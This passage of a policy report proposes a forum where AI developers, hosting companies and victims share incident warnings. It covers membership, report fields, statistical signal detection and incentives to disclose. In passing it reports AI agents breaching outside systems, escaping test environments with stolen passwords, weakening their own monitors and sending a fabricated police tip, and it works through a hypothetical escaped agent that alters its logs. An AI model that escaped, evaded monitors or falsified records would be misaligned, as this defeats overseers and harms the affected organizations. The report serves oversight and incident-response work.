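| Regulators | Complaints and compulsory reports from a whole industry | Events below the reporting threshold |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign capabilities and state-run campaigns | Ordinary failures at private companies |

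Open-weight models weaken the developers' advantage, because whoever downloads a model and runs it on their own machines has the logs. Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that a company can train a model on a stronger model's answers and copy its abilities without its safeguards. If the company then releases that copy openly, the developer of the original has little chance of seeing how people misuse it. In these cases, hosting companies, deployers and victims are the most likely sources of a warning.

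Companies harmed by AI agents have the weakest place in existing arrangements. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that the October federal guidance is written mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but none of the organizations hit in the incidents disclosed between July and October 2026 was doing either at the time. The article is an opinion piece by a security company executive with a stake in the subject, but his main point is sound. A developer can see what its agent tried to do, but only the affected organization can see the effects.

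That evidence also expires, because organizations typically keep these logs for only 90 days. By the same account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government health portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. The Australian notice would have arrived six days before the logs were due to be deleted, and the three companies could have deleted theirs before Google confirmed anything. A forum that hears from victims early can ask them to preserve the logs before anyone knows whose agent was responsible.

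### Breadth and candor

A forum that included everyone in the table would have excellent coverage but probably very little candor. A developer may tell a few engineers it knows about an embarrassing near miss, but it is unlikely to tell several hundred organizations, including its customers.

The Frontier Model Forum has six member firms. They can discuss a jailbreak of a competitor's model in detail, but no hospital or bank is a member, so none is there to report what happened afterwards. The Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 120 member organizations, including banks and infrastructure companies, but it lacks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose agents its members most need to know about.

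Trust is hard to extend to a larger group because the number of relationships grows much faster than the membership. Six members have 15 pairwise relationships to maintain, 20 have 190, and 321 have 51,360. Personal relationships matter for sharing information. GAO, the congressional watchdog, interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven other organizations about cyber threats, and 20 of the 21 said that relationships helped them exchange it (*Critical Infrastructure Protection*, 2023).

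The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) had 321 partners in May 2024. CISA launched it in August 2021 with nine companies, according to PubKGroup's *CISA Launches New Public-Private Defense Collaborative*. Three were cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft), three telecommunications companies (AT&T, Lumen and Verizon), and three security firms (CrowdStrike, FireEye Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks). All nine could observe many other organizations' systems or traffic, which gave this small group an unusually wide view.

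Even after the JCDC grew, its 321 partners came directly from only 12 of the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, leaving out dams, emergency services, government facilities and nuclear power. The JCDC also kept working in small groups. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* explain that most of its efforts involve no more than 20 organizations, and many involve far fewer, with the results shared more widely. That is a good reason to keep the group that reads raw reports below about 20 members and find another way to include everyone else.

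### How ISACs and the JCDC chose members

An ISAC draws its members from one sector or community, which largely determines who belongs. Members face similar threats and use similar equipment, and staff can write alerts for readers they know. GAO found that nine of the 14 federal agencies used ISACs to exchange threat information, five of them under formal agreements. Single-sector membership is a weakness for AI because a misbehaving agent may pass through a developer, a cloud company and a hospital, all in different sectors.

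The JCDC chose members across sectors for their expertise, their visibility into threats and their ability to act. CISA expected members to contribute information as well as receive it, and wanted their delegates to have operational jobs, such as threat analysis or incident response. It allowed some organizations a limited partnership and consulted independent researchers on particular problems. It also added members to fill gaps in its visibility. For industrial control systems, it formed a group with ten new member companies, including security vendors, integrators and distributors, according to CISA's *JCDC Success Stories*.

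These were sensible principles, but members complained about how CISA applied them. In February 2024, several unnamed participants told Politico that the JCDC suffered from mismanagement, acted slowly on tips and had too few technical experts (as recounted in The Record, *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria*). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that bureaucratic problems could leave participants confused and hamper sharing (Livesay 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration hub*).

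A June 2024 review by the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), was more favorable but found related faults. The committee reported consistent praise for the JCDC, especially for the fast two-way exchange of intelligence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But it called for less policy discussion and for clear criteria, within 60 days, on how to join and remain a member. It also recommended a "smart rolodex" of members and their skills, so that CISA could find the right partner for each case.

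Easterly (2024), in *Formal Response to Recommendations Provided on June 5, 2024*, accepted all three recommendations in October, four months after the review, but the completion date for the criteria was still "TBD". CISA was studying whether to divide members into communities by what they could see, what they were working on or what role they played. The JCDC was by then three years old and had more than 300 partners. An AI forum should write its criteria before it admits anyone, because removing a member is much harder than declining an application.

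### A new body or an existing one

IT-ISAC objects to an AI-specific center on principle as well as because of its cost. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate ISAC for phishing or customized malware. An ISAC's job is to rank all the threats its members face. The government can already send AI threat intelligence through trusted processes, sector ISACs can adapt it for their members, and the National Council of ISACs connects the sector ISACs.

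Meserole made a similar case to Congress in June 2026. He argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating institutions from scratch, and that channels should favour meaningful signals over volume. He and IT-ISAC both speak for existing bodies, so neither is neutral. But they are right that the field is crowded. GAO counted 11 methods that federal agencies already used to share cyber threat information, and asked CISA to assess whether the mix of central and sector-based methods was the best one.

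The case for a new forum rests on a kind of incident that IT-ISAC's argument does not cover. IT-ISAC's comparison with phishing assumes a human attacker using AI as a tool. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents came from a developer's own evaluation, and the most useful evidence was in that developer's logs, which sector ISACs could not access. The JCDC could have taken in such evidence, since Easterly wrote in the Oman Observer that its members included AI labs. But it was designed to defend against outside adversaries rather than to collect developers' reports about their own agents.

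One small new group should handle raw reports about AI behaviour, and the existing ISACs should handle nearly everything else. The new group might not need a new legal structure. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes ANCHOR-CI, a framework CISA created in mid-2026 for councils that bring government and infrastructure operators together. However, its role is advisory, and its authority lasts only two years unless the homeland security secretary extends it.

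### A layered membership

The design below has a core group that sees raw reports, sector representatives who see anonymized ones, and experts the forum calls in for particular cases. No AI body uses this design, and its numbers are illustrative.

The core would have 18 permanent seats: eight for developers, including some that release open-weight models; four for cloud and hosting companies; three for outside evaluators; and three for technical staff from CISA, the NSA and NIST's CAISSI. Two more seats would stay open for companies harmed in an ongoing case. Hugging Face would have taken a permanent seat as a hosting company, while a breached hospital would take a temporary one until its case closed. The core would then have up to 20 members, the most that CISA usually puts in one JCDC effort.

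Regulators with enforcement powers would stay out of the core, because their presence would give developers a strong reason to withhold reports of near misses. Regulators could still send in complaints and receive escalated cases. Intelligence would come mainly through the NSA, and much of it would be classified. Of the 21 organizations that GAO interviewed, 13 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as an obstacle. The core should therefore work from unclassified records by default and hold separate sessions for delegates with security clearances.

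The ISACs for finance, health, energy and water would represent their sectors, and state and local government would have its own representative. These members would receive anonymized reports and pass back what their own members notice. The main drawback is that anonymizing a report may remove details that would, for example, let a bank recognize the same agent in its logs. The secretariat should therefore keep technical traces that do not identify the source, and let ISAC analysts ask for more.

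Experts would come from a list modelled on the smart rolodex. A specialist in payment systems, for example, might examine an agent that moved money without permission, reading only the records for that case. Journalists and media auditors also fit best on this list, because they can tell the forum what they have found but could hardly promise to keep its other reports secret.

#### Chair and secretariat

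An independent chair would suit the forum better than an official or a member's employee. A government chair has easier access to people in power, which is why Easterly's proposal has the government convene the council. But the forum's fortunes would then depend on those of one agency. The chair should serve a fixed term, hold no shares in a member company and have a government deputy who can reach senior officials quickly.

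The secretariat needs its own permanent technical staff. The JCDC had few federal employees and relied on contractors even to write memos and arrange meetings. When one firm's contract lapsed in July 2025, the number of its contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. Over roughly the first year of the second Trump administration, CISA as a whole lost about a third of its personnel, and organizations that had relied on it turned to alternatives such as industry alliances, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reported that by late November 2026 the agency had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. This hiring is encouraging, but funding from both members and government, committed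 for several years, would be a safer way to support the secretariat's staff.

#### Delegates and conflicts of interest

Each core member would send an engineer who handles incidents or safety tests and has standing permission to share agreed kinds of records. Senior policy staff would have to ask someone else to interpret the logs. The Record quotes Easterly on how hard it is to get companies that usually deal with the government "through government affairs or through lawyers" to send technical staff instead. Each core member would also name an executive whom the chair can call when the company has to make a decision, such as whether to pause a test.

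A delegate whose company's model is under discussion should answer questions and then leave while the others judge the evidence. An evaluator should disclose which developers pay it and do the same when their models are discussed. Investments complicate this, because Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. One case could require several of the best-informed people to leave, so they should stay for the factual discussion and leave only for the judgement. As in the JCDC, membership should have no bearing on government contracts and should not amount to an endorsement.

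#### Admission and removal

An applicant for core membership should show that it can see warning signs the current members cannot, name an operational delegate, and agree to share information as well as receive it. The chair would judge applications by published criteria, and decisions could be appealed to people outside the membership. Developers that are already members should not have a veto, since they could use it to keep out a competitor.

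Leaking a report or using one for commercial advantage would be grounds for removal, but reporting something embarrassing never should be. A member that reports nothing is harder to judge because it may simply have had a quiet year. It could sign a statement that its staff had looked for warning signs, and would lose access to raw reports if it refused. An AI forum should also include some outsiders, to help ensure that it applies these rules fairly. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Act, a 2024 bill that the think tank FDD (2024) described, would have required a charter and performance metrics, but it drew its 25-member advisory council from the JCDC's own participants.

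### Members that are missing

The membership gap is most serious when a major developer declines to join. Cloud providers, evaluators and deployers can still report what they see of its models. Some of its information may reach the government because, as Meserole notes, many frontier developers already have direct voluntary channels with federal agencies. The forum could also offer the company a limited partnership like the JCDC's, so that it has a contact for urgent warnings but cannot read other members' raw reports.

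Outside evidence does not replace a company's own logs. Gomez and colleagues conclude that reporting should be mandatory because the organizations with the most evidence have the least reason to volunteer it. That argument would be hard to reject if one of the largest developers stayed out. The forum should at least publish the names of developers that decline to join, so that officials know whose evidence is missing.

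Foreign developers need different treatment depending on the country. A company in an allied country could join the core on the usual terms. American firms are very unlikely to describe unreleased models in front of a Chinese competitor, and Easterly's council would learn about Chinese developers through intelligence. Companies around the world can also run Chinese open-weight models, as Cohere did with Qwen, so much of the evidence about those models is available from other sources. The JCDC's continuous exchange with more than 100 cyber defence organizations abroad is a precedent for getting warnings to foreign developers. National centers of this kind could pass on a warning to a developer that has no seat.

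Some organizations are too small to attend. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers once ignored. A rural water utility cannot spare an engineer for regular meetings, so its ISAC has to represent it. But CyberScoop reported that two ISACs serving state and local governments had lost funding, so the forum may have to pay for some of its sector seats. People whom no sector body represents, such as the software maintainer whom the coding agent targeted, need a public reporting form and someone at the secretariat who reads their reports.

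## How reports are recorded and combined

A forum can compare two reports only if both contain details that could match. In the hypothetical case, the developer's engineer might write "agent made odd network calls, probably a bug". That may be accurate, but it would not help a hosting company trace a burst of strange logins. The engineer also has to fill in the form for an event she considers trivial, and a long form would deter many people in her position from reporting. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a federal AI incident hub, recommends forms that allow as much information as possible but require very little.

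### The minimum record

Eight fields would be enough for a first report. No AI body uses this exact record, and the entries below are invented. The last column gives the nearest field in the reporting framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries.

| Field | Entry in the hypothetical case | Nearest OECD field |
|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Opened 14 connections to an outside server | Description (mandatory) |
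| Task and permissions | Repair a program; no permission to use the internet | Task and level of autonomy (optional); nothing on permissions |
| Model family | Unreleased version of a named family | Name and version (optional) |
| Tools and contractors | Web browser; test environment run by an outside firm | Developer or deployer (optional); nothing on contractors |
| How someone noticed | Engineer reading logs for another reason | None |
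| Times of occurrence and detection | Tuesday, 02:14 UTC; noticed six days later | Date of first known occurrence (optional); nothing on detection |
| Confidence | High that it happened, low about why | None |
| Suspected cause | Faulty network filter | How the AI system relates to the incident (mandatory) |

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 fields for reporting an AI incident. The OECD chose them from 88 candidates, which it collected from four sources, including a portal for product recalls. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

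These are reasonable choices for an authority that wants to understand harms, but they suit weak signals less well because collecting those serves a different purpose. The engineer could choose "hazard" as the severity, which covers events that could plausibly lead to harm, but she would still have to name a type of harm although she knows of none. She could also leave out the date and the model, which the secretariat needs for matching. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) puts the policy goal first among seven dimensions of such a system.

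The OECD framework lets other bodies make more fields mandatory, so a forum could keep the OECD's terms where its fields overlap with the framework's and add its own fields for the rest. This would also help a company that later has to file a legal report about the same event. Dixon and Frase (2025) want the contents that *AI Incidents* defines for mandatory reports to inform voluntary and citizen reports too.

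The fields missing from the OECD's list serve practical purposes. A record of the agent's permissions shows whether it exceeded its limits or did something its operator had carelessly allowed. Contractors are included because they can contribute to an incident. According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left Anthropic's test machines connected to the live internet. The time between occurrence and detection shows how well a company's monitoring works. TechRadar also reports that 72 days passed before anyone noticed that an Anthropic model had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police.

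The report needs separate confidence entries for the connections and the cause, because the engineer can be certain about the connections and still be guessing at the cause. The engineer might start by classifying the cause as misuse or malfunction, the two broad classes NIST has used in a presentation. That classification has to remain provisional, because understanding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to the incident-response guidebook from In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies.

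The underlying evidence can stay with the developer until someone asks for it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October federal practices tell operators to preserve evidence including tamper-resistant logs of the agent's actions, its reasoning traces, and the actions that controls rejected. The rejected actions are especially useful to a forum because they are often the only trace of a near miss. A common format for sharing this evidence is still some way off. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports only that NIST plans to examine how information-sharing guidance should cover technical evidence and context.

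### Duplicates and identifying details

When the engineer's record arrives, the secretariat has to check whether someone has already reported the same event. One break-in can produce reports from the developer, the affected company and a contractor, each followed by corrections. If the secretariat counts these as three events, the forum will see a pattern that does not exist, but if it deletes two of the reports, it may lose what the affected company or the developer reported.

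It is better to give each event a number and file every report about it under that number. Analysts can then count the event once and still read every account of it. Staff should match reports on specific details, such as overlapping times or the same stolen password, and should be able to undo a match, because two similar reports from the same week may turn out to describe separate failures.

The secretariat also has to remove details that identify the reporter before other members read the record. Croxton and colleagues propose letting contributors reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Removing the company's name may not be enough, because the core group has only eight developers and a phrase like "an unreleased model with unusual skill in chemistry" may identify one of them.

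But removing details can destroy the link between two cases. Suppose the engineer records that the agent connected to a particular internet address at 02:14, and the hosting company records logins from that address at 02:16. The match is strong evidence that the agent used the outside server to reach the hosting company. An editor might change the first entry to "an external server, overnight" and the second to "logins from an unknown source". These changes would help protect both companies from embarrassment, but they would also prevent anyone from connecting the cases.

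The secretariat should therefore look for matches before it anonymizes anything. It would keep the full records under restricted access and prepare a separate copy for members. In that copy, a code would replace each address, account and company, and the same item would always get the same code. Members could then see that two reports shared an address without learning what it was.

The codes have to depend on a secret key. An ordinary hash scrambles text by a publicly known method, and the older type of internet address (IPv4) has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone could hash them all and find the address that matches a given code.

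A bank cannot search its own logs for a code, so in a serious case the secretariat would have to release the real address, even if that helped some members guess the source. Drug safety has a similar problem. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains that the written account in each report is essential for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. The public version of the US database omits those accounts to protect patients, so researchers may need a freedom of information request to check a suspicion properly.

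### Grouping reports by cause

Once the secretariat has a clean set of events, it can look for groups of related ones. Gomez and colleagues include patterns among their eight escalation criteria and propose grouping incidents that share a technical, capability or contextual cause within a set period. They borrow the idea from European financial regulation, which requires firms to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause.

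For example, two agents that escaped through the same flaw in a testing tool would share a technical cause. Agents from rival developers that had each learned to find and use stolen passwords would share a capability, even if their software had nothing else in common. Several agents that attacked real systems after their operators told them they were in a simulation would share a contextual cause, meaning one that lies in their circumstances.

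Each type needs its own time window. A flaw in a tool may matter for only a few weeks before someone repairs it, but a capability is likely to persist in later models. The hypothetical agent could belong to all three groups at once. The secretariat should allow this because it will not know the true cause for some time, but it can start with facts that are easier to establish, such as a shared contractor or model family.

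Grouping reports can reveal a serious problem in events that look minor individually. Users of xAI's Grok made non-consensual sexual images with it at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image at 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale and the whole pattern at 4 or 5. The higher rating is debatable, because they also report that no single category of harm reached level 4 by the scale's own descriptions, but one image is still not enough to judge the episode correctly.

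That case involved one company's product. A forum exists to do matching across providers, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge is harder. Developers would first have to describe similar behaviour in similar words. The October federal practices offer some help by directing operators to check similar agents for involvement or parallel failures after an incident. A forum could extend that check to other companies by sending them a short description and asking whether they have seen anything like it.

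### Counting across developers

Once reports are grouped, someone has to decide how many are too many. Suppose five developers each expect one event of a certain kind per quarter, and each sees two. If events occur independently at a steady average rate of λ per quarter, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* events as e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!. For one developer, λ is 1, and the probability of two or more events is 1 − e^(−1)(1 + 1), or 0.26. A developer would see such a quarter about once a year by chance, so few managers would act on it.

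Together, the five developers expect five events in the quarter but have ten. By chance alone, a count of ten or more has a probability of 0.03, so it would occur about once in eight years. The combined count is unusual enough to deserve attention, even though nobody has new evidence about any single event.

The 0.03 figure is the probability of a count this high if nothing has changed. It is not the probability that nothing is wrong, and it depends on assumptions that often will not hold for AI reports. The table shows how much the result changes when those assumptions fail.

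| Situation | Comparison | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 2 or more events, 1 expected | 0.26 |
| Five independent developers | 10 or more events, 5 expected | 0.03 |
| Each cause produces two events | 5 or more causes, 2.5 expected | 0.11 |
| Each cause affects all five developers | 2 or more causes, 1 expected | 0.26 |
| Staff now report twice as many of the events they see | 10 or more reports, 10 expected | 0.54 |
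| The secretariat tests 30 separate categories | At least one reaches 10 events, 5 expected in each | 0.62 |

Shared causes can undo the benefit of pooling. If all five developers use the same testing tool, and each fault in it produces one event at every company, then ten events represent only two faults, when the developers expected one. The probability of at least two faults occurring by chance is 0.26, the same as for a single company. Finding the faults would still be useful because the developers could repair the tool, but they should not present the ten events as ten independent pieces of evidence.

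After a widely publicized incident, engineers may start to report events they used to ignore, so the total rises even though the agents behave as before. A real increase can also be missed if some members don't report. Suppose the forum expects five reports from five developers and receives six, but two of the developers sent nothing. The probability of six or more reports when five are expected is 0.38, so the total looks ordinary. But the other three developers sent all six reports, and only three were expected from them. The probability of six or more in that case is 0.08. The secretariat therefore needs to know which members looked for events and found none.

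Testing many categories produces false alarms even when the reports are perfect. With 30 categories and five events expected in each per quarter, about one category will reach ten by chance every quarter. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5% would require a limit of 14 events, and the forum would then miss an increase like the one in the example.

A forum would do better to choose its categories in advance and treat a high count as a reason to read the reports closely. If the matter can wait, the forum can test the same category on the next quarter's reports. Analysts who create a category after noticing that some reports look alike need this second test most, because they have in effect already searched every category they might have noticed.

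### How drug safety finds signals in voluntary reports

The forum would often not know how many events to expect. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and the databases do not record how many people took each drug, so raw counts are misleading. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary study, cites 727 human reports for paracetamol in 2024 and 10 for meloxicam, another painkiller. Paracetamol probably has more reports because far more people take it.

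Regulators get around the missing number by comparing proportions. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the best-known version with reports from the UK's Yellow Card scheme. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs. These numbers are invented:

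| | Liver injury | Other reactions | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 14,700 | 15,000 |

Liver injury makes up 12 of 200 reports for drug X, or 6%, and 300 of 15,000 for the other drugs, or 2%, so the PRR is 3. Cutroneo and colleagues give a common set of thresholds for following up such a result: a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Here it is about 14, so drug X meets all three thresholds.

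Passing means only that people report liver injury unusually often for drug X. It does not show whether the drug causes liver injury or how many patients suffer it. The European Medicines Agency, which uses the PRR in its database, calls such results "signals of disproportionate reporting". Unlike the weak signals a forum collects, they require several reports and a comparison, but they still need investigation.

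When Evans and colleagues investigated the 481 signals their method produced for 1996 to 1998, they found that 70% were already known side effects and 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. This is a respectable result for a calculation that takes little effort, but it depends on having experts who can dismiss the other 400.

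An AI forum could use model families in place of drugs and kinds of behaviour in place of reactions. It might find, for example, that stolen passwords appear in an unusually large share of the reports about one family. It would not need to know how much anyone used each model. But it would inherit several biases, which *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes for medicines. The review lists four:

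- The Weber effect is a rise in reports during roughly the first two years after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. Newly released AI models would probably attract extra reports too.
- The notoriety effect is an increase in reports after a side effect receives publicity.
- The ripple effect is the spread of that increase to similar drugs. One developer's scandal could do the same to its competitors.
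- Masking occurs when many reports of a reaction to other drugs hide a signal for the drug in question.

Masking is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose the example also included 1,000 reports about another drug, one well known for liver injury, and 900 of them were about the liver. The share of liver reports among all other drugs would rise from 2% to 7.5%. The PRR for drug X would fall from 3 to 0.8, so its signal would disappear even though nothing about drug X had changed.

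Researchers can check for masking by changing the comparison group. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports in one comparison, and the researchers repeated their analysis against a much larger pool. They add that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Masking could be a bigger problem for an AI forum, which would have a small database, perhaps dominated by one developer, and would be used mainly to detect rare events.

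The PRR also gives developers an incentive to report trivial faults. If the maker of drug X sent in 200 more reports about trivial reactions, liver injury would fall to 12 of 400 reports and the PRR to 1.5, below the threshold. An AI developer that reported every small fault could lower its PRR in the same way, even unintentionally. The secretariat should therefore calculate the ratio separately for serious events.

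For now, a forum would have too few reports for the ratio to be useful. The small databases that Cutroneo and colleagues discuss hold at least 500 reports. A TechRadar writer counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that four leading developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and thinks the true number is over 80. Many cells of the table would contain one report or none if so few reports were divided among several model families and kinds of behaviour. In its first years, a forum would learn more from reading individual reports carefully than from calculating ratios.

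### Harms without a single event

All these methods count events, but a *standing condition* is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found severe "disempowerment potential" (roughly, a risk that the AI distorts a person's beliefs or choices) in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, though the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025.

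A forum that escalated ongoing harm whenever it was present would escalate every week, and officials would soon stop reading its reports, but it might never escalate if it waited for one severe event. Banks have the same problem with fraud, which never stops, so they measure their normal losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance.

Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI, with an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm as the trigger. OpenAI's figures imply about 700 million weekly users. If the forum set a tolerance of 0.09%, a rise from 0.07% to that level would mean about 140,000 more people a week showed the risk factors. The distribution might change if cases shifted from adults to teenagers while the overall rate stayed at 0.07%.

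A trigger based only on change treats the existing level as acceptable, but half a million people a week may already be too many. If the number of users doubled, a million people would show the risk factors and the rate would not change. The Bank of England requires financial firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable, and a forum should likewise set an absolute limit as well as a limit on change.

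Neither limit is usable without a baseline, and AI mostly lacks baselines. Gomez and colleagues want developers to agree on categories of harm first, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. In banking, too, comparisons became possible only after banks reported losses in agreed categories. OpenAI's risk factors and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap but differ, so nobody can add the two figures together or use them to tell which company has the larger problem. Both figures also come from one-off studies. If each company sets its own baseline, a company with a high rate of harm will treat that rate as normal.

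Public databases cannot fill the gap. The OECD's incident monitor starts from media reports, which probably cover only a small subset of incidents, according to its *Expert Group on AI Incidents* page. Methods for monitoring systems after release are also immature. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor them.

Baselines are nearly as scarce for agent incidents. Lebanon24's Arabic-language article *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* gives a rare example, reporting that one unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about four per 100,000. The article is sponsored, so the figure is weak evidence, but evaluation totals from every developer would let the secretariat tell whether incidents had doubled because agents were behaving worse or because companies were running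 twice as many tests.

A baseline from a short history is unreliable. In the pooled example, the expected five events might simply be last quarter's count. The probability that at least ten of 15 events would fall in the second of two equal quarters by chance is then 0.15, rather than 0.03. Data from several quiet quarters would make the comparison more reliable, but developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may behave differently enough to need a new baseline.

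### The most dangerous plausible explanation

Because the forum will have few reports and poor baselines, much of its analysis will have to be qualitative. Easterly wants her council to look for the most dangerous plausible explanation but does not say how, so the procedure here is an illustration.

The secretariat begins with the ordinary explanation, which in the hypothetical case is that the three records are unrelated. The most dangerous plausible explanation is that the agent left its test environment, used a stolen password to enter the hosting company's systems, and still has access. To count as plausible, an explanation should fit all the records and require only abilities that evaluators have seen in a comparable model.

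Before anyone looks at the evidence, the members write down what would refute the explanation. If the strange logins began an hour before the agent's test run, the agent did not start them. If the password belonged to an account the agent could not have reached, the explanation becomes much less likely. Staff can check the times in a few minutes, so they should do that first. A full search of the hosting company's systems can wait until the quick checks have failed to rule out the explanation.

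A useful check gives different results under the two explanations. A clean log from the agent's environment would not help much, because an escaped agent might have altered it. A TechRadar article notes that agents have weakened their own monitors before, and recommends treating an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim. Records that the agent could not alter, such as the hosting company's login history, are better evidence. Under the federal practices, people should also verify the key facts, and AI models from outside the agent's model family should cross-check them.

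This method can go wrong if members keep revising the frightening explanation to fit evidence against it. If the login times do not match, someone may suggest that the agent falsified the clocks, and if the clocks are accurate, that a second agent was involved. Each addition makes the explanation harder to refute but also less likely. The secretariat should record each revised version as a new explanation, with its own date and test, and mark the original as refuted. If nobody can name obtainable evidence that would count against an explanation, the forum can keep it on file but should not spend members' time on it.

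## Why competing developers share or withhold warnings

Every method for combining reports depends on developers sending them. In the hypothetical case, sharing the engineer's report would take staff time and expose the developer to legal risk, while the hosting company and rival developers would get most of the benefit. A sensible manager could therefore decide to keep the report inside the company.

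### What disclosure costs and what it brings

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains the legal fear. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need those details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor could use them to establish what the company knew and when. (A safe harbor can reduce this cost.)

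A good report also helps competitors, because they can learn from an account of how an agent got around a control something about what the model can do and how its developer trains and tests it.

The damage to a company's reputation is harder to predict. Customers may think a developer is careless, or suspect it of boasting about how powerful its models are. According to thezvi's commentary *openai shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI kept one candid report about a misaligned internal model off its official account because it worried about seeming to promote itself.

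A planned share offering makes disclosing or withholding an incident more consequential. In late October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. A new incident can lower the price of an offering or delay it, but if an old one comes out afterwards, investors may sue over what the company left out. The company therefore has a reason to disclose what it knows well before the sale, but also a reason to put off searching for old incidents until the sale is over.

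Developers benefit from sharing warnings, though mostly indirectly. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that sharing lets others "investigate the same problems, test our explanations, and improve mitigations". If its rivals also share warnings, a company can fix a fault before its own agents run into it. Developers' reputations are also linked to some extent. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

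In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said reporting could open companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, disagreed. She said a well-designed system would reduce that risk because a company could show that it had learned from others' incidents and made improvements. Both could be right, since a record of the warnings a company received would help it in court if it had acted on them and hurt it if it had ignored them.

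### A model with six firms

In a small model with invented numbers, six firms each hold one warning. A firm that shares its warning loses 5 points, mainly through legal risk and damage to its reputation. It gains 1 point, perhaps because a rival explains the fault, and each of its five rivals gains 2.

Sharing one warning therefore produces 1 + (5 × 2) = 11 in benefits at a cost of 5, so the six firms together are better off by 6. But the firm that shares loses 4. The table shows what one firm receives, depending on how many of its rivals share.

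| Rivals that share | Firm shares | Firm withholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 |

In every row, a firm does better by 4 if it withholds. If all six firms withhold for this reason, each gets 0, although each would have got 6 if all had shared. This can happen even if no firm is malicious or indifferent to safety.

The forum can change the result by giving reports only to firms that contribute. When all five rivals share, access to their reports is worth 10. Suppose the forum has probability *p* of catching a firm that withholds and cutting off its access. The firm then expects 10(1 − *p*) from withholding and 6 from sharing, so sharing is better only if *p* is above 0.4.

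That threshold applies only if everyone else contributes. If only *k* rivals share, access is worth 2*k* and the threshold becomes 2/*k*, which is 0.5 with four rivals and 0.67 with three. With two, sharing breaks even only when detection is certain. A forum with these payoffs needs at least four contributors to get started, and it can fail if a few of them stop.

Cutting off a firm's access also means its engineers might miss a warning about a dangerous flaw in their own model. The forum could keep sending urgent warnings to everyone and withhold only the rest. If 4 of the 10 warnings are urgent, a firm that withholds its own warnings risks losing only 6, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67.

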